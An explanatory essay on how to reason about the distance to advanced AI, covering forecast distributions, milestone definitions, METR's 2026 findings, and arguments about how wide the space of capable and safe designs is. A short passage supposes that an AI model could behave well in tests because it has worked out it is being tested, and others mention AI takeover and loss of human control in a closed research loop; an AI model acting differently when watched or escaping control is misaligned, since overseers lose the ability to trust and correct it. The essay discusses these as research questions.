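# How to reason about the distance to advanced AI when progress is deeply uncertain

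## What distance to advanced AI means, and why it is hard to know

Advanced AI is a loose term for artificial intelligence that could do most or all of the thinking work people now do, or more. For decades researchers have tried to estimate how far off it is, using surveys, betting markets, statistical models and argument. The most familiar target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary a good deal. Superintelligence is a further target and means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

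The estimates matter because people use them to decide whether AI development should continue as it is, slow down or halt. Slowing down, lately called "pacing", means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve. A halt would stop that improvement for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. The choice became more pressing in November 2026, when METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

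People drew very different conclusions from this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers sometime in 2027, and called for a pause or substantial pacing. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers pacing and has written two essays on it. Mowshowitz covers the second in *AI #197* (2026). Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but concluded in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were revising their views too quickly in response to them.

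### Distance, pace and arrival time

Forecasters usually state the date when they expect AI to reach a milestone, meaning a defined level of capability whose arrival someone could check. The date combines two judgements without showing either. One is the distance, or how much remains between present systems and the milestone. The other is the pace, or how much of that distance the field covers in a year.

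An invented example shows that people can agree on the distance but not the date, or on the date but not the distance. Suppose the best systems can handle software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and the milestone is tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Getting there takes seven doublings (16, 32, 64 and so on up to 2,048). The pace of this kind of growth is often stated as a doubling time, which is how long each doubling takes. Ana thinks the doubling time is four months, so she expects arrival in 28 months. Ben accepts her distance but thinks the doubling time is seven months, so he expects arrival in 49. Chloe thinks the milestone should be much longer than a working year and puts the distance at 14 doublings, but she expects one every two months, so she also arrives at 28 months. Ana and Chloe agree on the date but disagree about both the distance and the pace.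 If good evidence then shows that doublings take four months, Ana has no reason to change her forecast, while Chloe's becomes 56 months.

Real forecasts are just as sensitive. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), ran the model with a steady exponential trend and got full automation of coding in 2034. When he changed only the doubling time, to the faster figure of about four months that recent data suggested, he got 2030.

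In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the METR findings persuaded him that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, and that the field was moving towards it faster. He treats it as a separate question whether progress would then accelerate to superintelligence through a feedback loop in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, and his view on that changed only moderately. Williams (2026) draws a related distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The main claims of people who expect superintelligence soon each combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale, so someone can accept the direction but reject the speed.

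### A road or a search

Behind many of the disputes are two different pictures of what AI developers are doing.

On one view, forecasters can see how far AI has come and know roughly how fast it has been improving, so if they can work out what level counts as advanced AI, they can estimate the remaining distance. The AI Futures Project's forecasters take a measured trend in the length of coding task that AI can complete, estimate the length that would amount to full automation of coding, and adjust for factors that might change the trend.

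On the other picture, they are searching for something. A man looking for a ring in a field knows how much of the grass he has covered, but not how close he is to the ring. It may be under the next tuft or in a different field. Steve Newman argued for a version of this in a 2023 essay in his newsletter, Am I Stronger Yet. He wrote that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. In three fields, real progress showed that the goal was further away than it had seemed. Developers of self-driving cars couldn't learn about the trouble caused by windblown rubbish until the cars could stay in their lanes, and nobody seems to have foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Cancer researchers found that drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and learned that they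 were dealing with many diseases. People once thought chess required general thinking, until programs played it well without any.

If progress toward advanced AI is like travel along a road, an impressive result shortens the distance left, but if it is like a search, the result may only rule out one place to look, and may even show that the field is bigger than we thought. The search won't necessarily be long, though. Newman himself warned that particular tasks can be solved unexpectedly quickly because they turn out not to need general intelligence.

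Since 2023, the progress people can measure has fit the road picture better than the search picture. Newman described the language models of that year as good at tasks a person could do in a few minutes, in a single pass. By December 2025, METR's estimate of the task length one model could handle was nearly five hours, and the figure has kept rising. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by claims about the limits of current methods, because so many have proved wrong in the last decade. But he takes two possible limits seriously, which are that models may not be able to keep learning after training or to learn from as little data as people need. He doesn't know how far the field has come toward human level on either, and that uncertainty fits the search picture. It seems quite possible that the road picture fits the automation of software work, while the search picture fits some of what lies beyond it.

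### Risk and deep uncertainty

Much ordinary planning deals with odds that people can measure. A life insurer doesn't know which of its customers will die this year, but its long records let it estimate with some confidence how many will. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for cases like this and used "uncertainty" for cases where people can't measure the odds.

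Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave the harder case a fuller definition. Deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these things:

- the right model of how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another
- the probabilities to attach to the important quantities in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

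Advanced AI meets all of these conditions. Experts disagree about whether automated research would compound or run short of computing power, which is a dispute about the model. Forecasters who share a model put different numbers into it. People who agreed on the model and the numbers could still disagree about how much delay to new medicines is worth accepting to lower the chance of a catastrophe. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

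Anyone can name the odds at which they would bet on something, and those odds are a probability, whatever they are based on. This is a reasonable objection to Knight's distinction, and AI forecasters name such odds all the time. But they have no way to check them. An insurer finds out every year whether its tables were right, whereas Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has no stock of resolved forecasts against which to test anyone's judgement.

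A forecaster does better to give a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each range of possible dates, than a single date. Half the probability falls before the median date, a tenth before the 10th percentile and nine tenths before the 90th. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. His 10th percentile is five years before the median, while his 90th is more than fifty years after it. This long tail of late dates is typical of forecasts about an advance that might come soon but might also need something nobody has thought of.

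The average of a forecast can be misleading when the forecast has a long tail, because a very long possible wait pulls the average up. If a forecast gives equal probability to waits of 2, 4, 6, 15 and 60 years, the median wait is 6 years but the average is more than 17. Two people with identical beliefs could quote those two figures and appear to disagree by more than a decade.

The distribution itself can also be wrong, as an example from the AI Futures Project in 2026 shows. In August, Kokotajlo forecast a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Even the most aggressive of the group's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. When METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues read it as implying a factor of 1.7. Although an event with a 4% chance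 can happen, the group took this one as a sign that its model was mistaken. It listed several possible reasons but couldn't settle on one. A forecaster's percentiles give little protection against this kind of error, because they come from the same model.

Lempert and colleagues warned that a policy tuned to a best guess may fail when events turn out differently. Mowshowitz later applied this idea to AI, arguing that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or would fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

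### Choosing the milestone

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive means little unless the forecaster says what counts as advanced AI. Descriptions of it have changed over the years. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later proposal was a machine that could walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 under one description and 2116 under another.

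The distance to advanced AI is hard to judge partly because a capability can exist for some time before many people use it, and longer before it changes society. Sarma and colleagues treat these as separate arrivals, and point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so past delays may be a poor guide to how long AI will take to have its effects.

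Four milestones come up again and again, and they would look very different on the day they arrived.

The nearest milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project defines it as the point at which the leading AI company, if it had to give up either its human programmers or AI help with coding, would give up the programmers. In practice the company might well keep both, so outsiders would probably not notice when this point was reached. Even the company's managers would have to infer it from how slowly work went when the AI was unavailable.

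A Superhuman AI Researcher can choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results, as well as code. An AI qualifies if a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The company's employees would see research moving faster and needing them less and less. Outsiders might see a series of improved models, or little change if the company didn't release its best ones.

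AI that beats top experts at all tasks is called Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. The AI Futures Project's working test is whether a system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Because the test is about what the system could do, nearly everyone in those jobs would still be working when such a system first existed, and it might take the three months of preparation to convince doubters. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Tadepalli objects that evidence about automated AI research doesn't show that the further step to TED-AI is easy, since that step may depend on data from other fields that no amount of AI research can produce.

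AI that has transformed the economy is a different sort of milestone, because testing a model in a laboratory could not show that it had been reached. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky originally described transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and forecasters often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Statisticians would find that acceleration in the national accounts some time after it had begun.

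Once the milestone is fixed, distance still needs a unit, and each of the available ones misses something.

| Unit of distance | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Doublings in the length of task, in skilled-human time, that AI can complete | How long is long enough, and work that nobody can score reliably |
| Effective compute | Growth in training computation, adjusted for better algorithms | The same input can yield different abilities, and companies keep many of the figures private |
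| Uplift | The factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work | People misjudge their own speed-up, and faster researchers still have to wait for experiments |
| Revenue | Growth in AI companies' sales, up to most of the world economy | Earlier technology booms levelled off, and no sales figure marks a capability |
| Human-only time | Years that today's researchers would need without further help from AI | The figure is a judgement, and AI help shortens the real wait |
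| Test scores | The share of human mental abilities that AI matches | The last few points may be much the hardest |
| Missing ideas | Known unsolved problems, such as learning on the job | The size of each problem, and any that nobody has noticed |

The gap in the table's first row amounts to nearly three and a half years of disagreement between people who share the same data and trend line. Kokotajlo wondered whether an Automated Coder needs to handle tasks that take one month or a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as one month, which is a little over ten doublings at four months each.

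### The case that there is no destination

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, think AGI is the wrong thing to measure distance to. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI Snake Oil, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had gone off, and because it changed the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will be able to doubt whether AGI has arrived, and that it won't change the world immediately.

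Narayanan and Kapoor argue that OpenAI's old definition of AGI, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a property of a machine. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows AI systems to run large experiments on people, which it won't, however clever the systems become. They also object that definitions based on human-like understanding are hard to apply because it is difficult to see inside the system, and that definitions based on test scores encourage companies to chase the scores. "We'll know it when we see it" had already failed as a test by the spring of 2025, when some commentators saw OpenAI's o3 model as AGI and others saw it as a marginal improvement.

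The argument about impact is the stronger of the two. An AI system's power depends on what people allow it to do, which they can decide separately from what it is capable of doing. Economic effects come only after products, training, reorganised firms and new laws. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), has this as its thesis. It calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, since both changed a great deal over decades. If that thesis is right, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives a business or a government no reason to do anything in particular.

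This is hard to answer as an objection to the word "AGI", and several people who expect very rapid change have more or less conceded it. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term in favour of narrower milestones. So does Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. In January 2026 she proposed a replacement in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence: a population of AI systems, with the chips, factories and robots behind it, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She chose it because her concern is AI takeover, and said that other purposes call for other milestones. The two camps also agree, in their joint Asterisk statement *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is broadly a normal technology until what they call strong AGI arrives.

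Some developments may still be worth measuring the distance to. The AI Snake Oil essay itself makes an exception for AI that improves itself without limit, and says early warning of it is important. Narayanan went further in a note of September 2026. He still denied that automating research tasks leads to an intelligence explosion, or even reliably to faster progress, and he expects humans to remain necessary for work that nobody can specify as a task. But he argued that humans could lose control in a closed loop, where AI builds its successors without human involvement, and that this loop is a better target for regulation than superintelligence. A regulator who accepts that argument will want to know how far off the closed loop is.

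Anthropic has tied a threshold of this kind to its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating that research rather than extra computing power or some other input. This threshold is far more specific than AGI, but people still disagree about whether it has been met. Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it. Outsiders can't easily settle this because the public version of the report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

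## Judging whether the target is a wide region or a narrow point among possible designs

An estimate of the distance to a milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher depends partly on how many designs would reach it within the design space, the set of all systems that people could build. Most of those systems do nothing useful. If many different designs would reach the milestone, developers may come across one sooner, without fully understanding why it works. If only a few would, developers may first need a deep understanding of intelligence, or a great deal of luck.

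### The counting argument

One common argument for a tiny target goes like this:

1. An AI system is a program, and a program is a string of bits (zeros and ones). There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so even short programs are astronomically numerous.
2. Almost all of these strings crash or produce noise.
3. Intelligent programs are therefore a minute fraction of all programs.
4. Finding something that rare should take a vast number of attempts, so advanced AI must be very far off.

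Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for stressing how large the space of possible minds is. In a 2008 essay he considered only minds that take a trillion bits or fewer to specify. The number of strings that long has about 300 billion digits, and Yudkowsky pointed out that any claim about how all minds behave has a chance to be false for each of those strings. He was warning people not to assume that an AI would want what humans want. He didn't conclude that capable AI would be hard to build, and has spent years warning that companies will build it.

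The philosopher Aaron Sloman had written about the same space in 1984, in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, and was more interested in its shape. He thought it had many divisions rather than a single line between minds and mindless things. He wanted researchers to map which kinds of design produce which abilities, something a count of programs doesn't show.

The first three steps of the counting argument are true, but the fourth follows only if developers pick programs at random. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the counting argument to a creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because so few chains of amino acids do anything. In modern AI, picking at random would mean filling a large neural network with random numbers and never training it. The counting argument is right that such a network would output noise, but developers train the networks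 they build.

### Blind and guided search

Suppose a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of designs works. Someone who tries designs at random will need about 2ᵏ attempts on average. If k is 100, that is about 10³⁰ attempts, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second.

A machine might work only when all 100 of its switches are in the right positions. Someone who learns nothing from a failed attempt has to search blindly. But if a display shows how many switches are right, the searcher can flip one switch at a time, keeping the change if the number goes up and reversing it if the number goes down. This takes only about 100 attempts, even though the working setting is as rare as before, because the searcher now learns something from each failure.

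The biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His target was a line from Hamlet, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸ possible strings of that length, or about 10⁴⁰. (In the terms used above, k is about 133.) Dawkins's program started with a random string, made copies of it with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and repeated the process from that copy. In the three runs he reported, it took 43, 64 and 41 generations to reach the target. Other versions take tens or hundreds of generations, depending on the error rate and the number of copies. Even at 100 copies a generation, 64 generations would produce only 6,400 strings.

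However, the program could pick the closest string only because Dawkins had given it the target, and he acknowledged that evolution has no such distant goal. The scoring also made the search unusually easy, because each correct letter counted regardless of the others. The example shows that cumulative selection can be enormously faster than chance, but not that it will be fast on a problem where nobody knows the answer.

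That requires the partial successes to lie close enough together. Gyges gives the example of the proteins that let people see red and green, which are about 96% similar. Evolution would be extremely unlikely to produce the green one from nothing, but it can fairly easily produce it by altering the red one. Evolution can make progress wherever small changes bring small improvements, however large the space of designs is, but not where an improvement requires many changes at once.

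Suppose the hundred switches come in ten groups of ten, and the display shows only how many whole groups are right. Each group has 1,024 settings, so the search takes at most about 10,000 attempts. With two groups of fifty, it could take about 2 × 10¹⁵. If each attempt were a day-long training run, a large industry could manage 10,000 of them but not 10¹⁵. The difficulty comes almost entirely from the longest stretch in which the searcher can't tell whether things are getting better. Feedback can also mislead, when a design improves for a while and then reaches a point where every small change makes it worse.

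AI developers are in a better position than evolution but a worse one than Dawkins. They don't know what the finished design looks like, but they can score what a system produces. A language model in training predicts the next word of a text, and the training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers slightly, each in the direction that would have reduced the error. This gives far more information than learning only that an attempt failed. Developers search for better training methods by cruder trial and error, guided by test results. They can't tell in advance whether better scores lead all the way to the milestone, which depends partly on whether current methods lack key ideas.

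### What evolution can and cannot tell us

Human brains are physical systems with human-level intelligence, so the target contains at least one design. Evolution produced that design without any understanding of intelligence.

A few writers think computers can't reach AGI at all. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, whether or not a computer produces the model. That may well rule out an exact copy of a person, but an Automated Coder could do a programmer's work by very different means. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that flawed tests and contaminated training data have inflated AI's benchmark scores. This is a good reason to distrust particular scores, but it doesn't show that the abilities are impossible.

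The fact that blind evolution produced intelligence may be very weak evidence that intelligence is easy to find, because of a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in 10²⁰. In a big enough universe it will still arise somewhere, and everyone who wonders about the odds will live on a planet where it did. They would see the same success in their own past whether the odds were one in 10²⁰ or one in two.

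How far this weakens the inference depends on an unresolved dispute about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. On one approach, their existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers, which favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom didn't rely on settling this dispute, and also looked for evidence less distorted by the selection effect.

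Other animals provide some evidence about how wide the target is. Our own ancestors had to become intelligent for us to be here asking the question, but octopuses did not. *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (Coombs and Trestman, 2025) claims that complex brains and complex cognition evolved independently at least three times, in vertebrates, in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) and in arthropods such as insects. It links all three cases to a small set of traits that animals use to guide targeted movement by sight. Other researchers have challenged parts of this account. If it is roughly right, though, the evolution of fairly clever animals from simple ones was not a fluke. It is weaker evidence about the further step to animals that can do science, since neither octopuses nor insects do, and it can't rule out luck in anything the three groups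 inherited from a common ancestor.

The timing of human evolution provides some more evidence. If our ancestors had to pass through several extremely unlikely steps before Earth became uninhabitable, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the available time. Humans and chimpanzees separated only several million years ago, while Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more, so it is unlikely that several such steps occurred after the separation.

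*Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that the target is narrow. The essay conjectures that the work of finding an intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length. It divides human intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection could improve step by step, and a hard one, which appeared by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. On this view, engineers would have to copy the hard module from the brain because no one could find another.

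Some readers objected that chimpanzees already solve problems and seem self-aware, which suggests that any lucky step came earlier. Another objection was that a problem can be exponentially hard in general but still manageable at the size people care about, and the essay's author agreed that this might be true of human-level AI. Another reader wanted more justification for using the essay's measure of complexity, which combines a program's length with its running time, to judge how hard AGI is. The author later called the essay's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". The scenario is consistent with the evidence, but I would not claim more for it, because it requires one enormous stroke of luck at just the point where we have no other species to compare.

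Tsvi Benson-Tilsen accepts the existence proof but doubts that it brings AI much closer. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he points out that "self-play", in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, lacks much of what evolution had. Living things competed in a world where they kept facing new and richer problems. Evolution also took a great deal of serial time, meaning steps that had to happen one after another, which more computers would not shorten. If researchers tried to rerun evolution on computers, Benson-Tilsen would expect almost nothing to happen at first. Shortcuts that reduced the computation needed might also remove whatever had made evolution work.

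This is a strong objection to the idea that computing power alone could repeat what evolution did, but it has less force against developers who start from a different point than evolution did. Benson-Tilsen himself notes that animal breeders succeed without understanding genetics because they select from a stock that evolution has already refined. He thinks AI developers have no such stock, while Gyges thinks human writing and earlier AI systems provide one. Much of the disagreement about the size of the target is therefore about how much of what a mind needs is in human text. If most of it is there, developers are starting close to the target. They may be starting far from it if the text contains the results of thinking but not the ability to produce new ideas.

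### A claimed proof that learning cannot get there

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most formal case for a narrow target in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that as situations become more complex, the resources needed grow so fast that no realistic amount would be enough.

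They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data on human behaviour contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a program that does the job is certain to exist. She draws examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

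Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If people might do any of 5 things out of 100, a random choice would be human-like 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, so the requirement is very weak.

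The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw examples from a distribution and knows that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, the solver could run it several times on the puzzle's examples, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and see whether the best one beat chance. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, contradicting Hirahara's result, so they conclude that no efficient learning method exists.

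In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues use D in two ways. When they describe the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof requires a learner that can handle all such distributions, including data from a cryptographic scrambling function, while Dr Ingenia only needs one that can handle human behaviour.

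Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof still holds, yet neural networks learned to recognise those images in 2012. The same steps would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or lighter than a mid-grey. The proof establishes that some distributions are too hard for any efficient learner, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't establish that human behaviour is one of them.

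One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can follow any algorithm they are given, so human behaviour must contain some of the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation. Learning becomes much easier when the data include those steps. If someone removes them, the problem may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, like predicting a coded message without the key. A successful repair would also have to define "human-like" precisely and deal with the assumptions built into particular learning methods.

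Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case when they object to calling AGI inevitable. Nobody has proved that an efficient route exists, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have. But they also predict that AI systems will fail to match human behaviour "even approximately", however impressive they look. That prediction is hard to reconcile with models that complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours.

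Anyone who thinks that producing minds is intractable in general has to explain how Earth, a physical system, produced people. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that there are two possible explanations. One is that P = NP, which would make a huge class of apparently intractable problems tractable, contrary to what most computer scientists believe. The other is that human intelligence was an exponentially unlikely accident, in which case the selection effect applies again. It seems simpler to doubt that producing minds is intractable.

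### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation, which show that any two search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. People sometimes cite these theorems as a further reason to think that general intelligence is out of reach.

For example, someone sees the sequence 1, 1, 1 and has to predict whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If every four-digit sequence is equally likely, then 1110 is as likely as 1111, so seeing the three 1s doesn't help, and no method can be right more than half the time.

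The result assumes that all problems are equally likely, but in the real world they aren't. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the tasks that matter in it are far from a uniform sample of all conceivable tasks. The paper also cites work by Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick, who traced some of the success of neural networks to regularities in physics, such as the fact that things mostly affect what is near them.

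The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so if they ruled out AGI, they would rule out human intelligence too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun doubts that the child would ever see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene.

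The theorems do imply that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. Anyone estimating the distance to AGI therefore can't assume that methods that suit text will suit everything else. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find the right biases for AGI, but that would be because of the particular problems and methods involved, and the theorems give no reason to expect it.

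### Capable designs and safe designs

The target so far has been any capable design. It is smaller, and might be much smaller, if the design must also be safe, meaning that it does what people intend and doesn't work against them. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, a great many capable designs might have goals that people would hate.

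Gyges objects that this is another counting argument. MIRI has long predicted that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however developers train it, and Gyges thinks such confidence makes sense only if you picture a random draw from all possible goals. Developers train AI largely on human writing, and each model resembles the one before, so Gyges describes the process as a search from where we are rather than a random draw.

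So any argument that relies only on the number of bad goals fails. But guided search depends on feedback, and feedback about safety is worse than feedback about capability. When a model writes faulty code, the program fails visibly. A model that behaves well in a test may have good aims or may have worked out that it is being tested, and it gets the same score either way. If the machine with 100 switches had 20 more that determined whether it was safe but didn't affect the display, the searcher could still get the first 100 right in about 100 attempts. But the display would be the same for all of the roughly one million settings of the other 20.

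The illustration may overstate the difficulty, because it treats those 20 switches as random. If training on human writing tends to put most of them in the right positions, a developer could do well without seeing them. Gyges concedes that this help disappears when the training has nothing to do with human values, as in pure mathematics. So the size of the safe target may depend on how developers train their systems, and could shrink as they rely more on automatically scored tasks. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims several proofs of impossibility, including a "Can't Find It" barrier. Any such proof has to meet Guerzhoy's challenge to van Rooij and colleagues, and show that the systems people actually build are among the hard cases.

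Forecasters define nearly all their milestones by capability. Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in two years has not predicted when a company could safely leave one to work alone. If a wide range of designs would be capable but only a narrow range would also be safe, the two dates could be far apart.

### Observations that would tell a wide target from a narrow one

Perhaps the most useful evidence would be different methods arriving at similar abilities, as separate groups of animals seem to have done. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the target is wide. She thinks an unrelated method has a 60% chance of matching today's models within five years if the target is wide, and a 20% chance if it is narrow. If one does, she should raise her probability that the target is wide to 75%. A second unrelated success would raise it to 90%.

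A second success that copied the first adds little evidence that the target is wide. The similarity of today's leading models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Most are variants of the transformer, a neural network design from 2017, and their developers train them on overlapping text and read each other's papers. Their success does suggest that many variations on this design work, and so that the target is not a single point. A comparable system built on different principles, or trained without human writing, would be much stronger evidence about the rest of the design space.

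Changing a working system can also show how wide the target is. Most moderate changes to the system's size, data or structure should reduce its performance only slightly if the target is a wide region, while many of them should destroy the ability altogether if it is a narrow point. Failed attempts are evidence of this too, but outsiders rarely see them because companies publish the training runs that worked.

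Half-finished versions of an ability are also evidence. If they are already useful and improve steadily, developers can use those improvements as a guide. Years of effort with no improvement, followed by a sudden success that nobody can reproduce without the exact recipe, would suggest a narrow target. Benson-Tilsen expects large simulations of evolution to produce almost nothing, which can be tested more directly. If several produced steadily more capable creatures without much help from their designers, that would count against his view.

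None of these observations would settle how wide the safe target is unless researchers could also check how the systems behave when they have no reason to think anyone is watching. If models trained in very different ways all behaved well under those conditions, and kept doing so as they became more capable, it would be reasonable to think safe designs were common too.

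## Counting the pieces that are still missing

Even if many designs would count as advanced AI, developers may still lack something they all need. Forecasters have tried to count what is missing by scoring AI against a list of human abilities, multiplying the probabilities of every necessary step, and guessing how many new ideas are still needed. Their answers range from "about halfway there" to a 1 in 250 chance that a very demanding version of AGI arrives by 2043.

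### Scoring AI against human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Its list of ten broad abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test results tend to correlate in people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and evaluators score an AI system on tasks adapted from tests for people. A system that gets all 100 points counts as an AGI.

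OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-authored the definition, and Hiscott consider how hard the remaining points would be to get. They sort advances in AI into three sizes: business-as-usual engineering, "standard breakthroughs" about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024, and "paradigm shifts" as big as the transformer. They think business-as-usual engineering will probably close every gap except one.

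| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Advance needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Little or none |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | One standard breakthrough |
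| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Ordinary engineering |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Ordinary engineering |

The evidence for "ordinary engineering" is stronger for some abilities than for others. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, an OpenAI model from May 2024 scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%. People averaged 88.9%, so the gap seems to be closing. On a test of whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than guessing. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to improve this too, but they had no trend to support that expectation.

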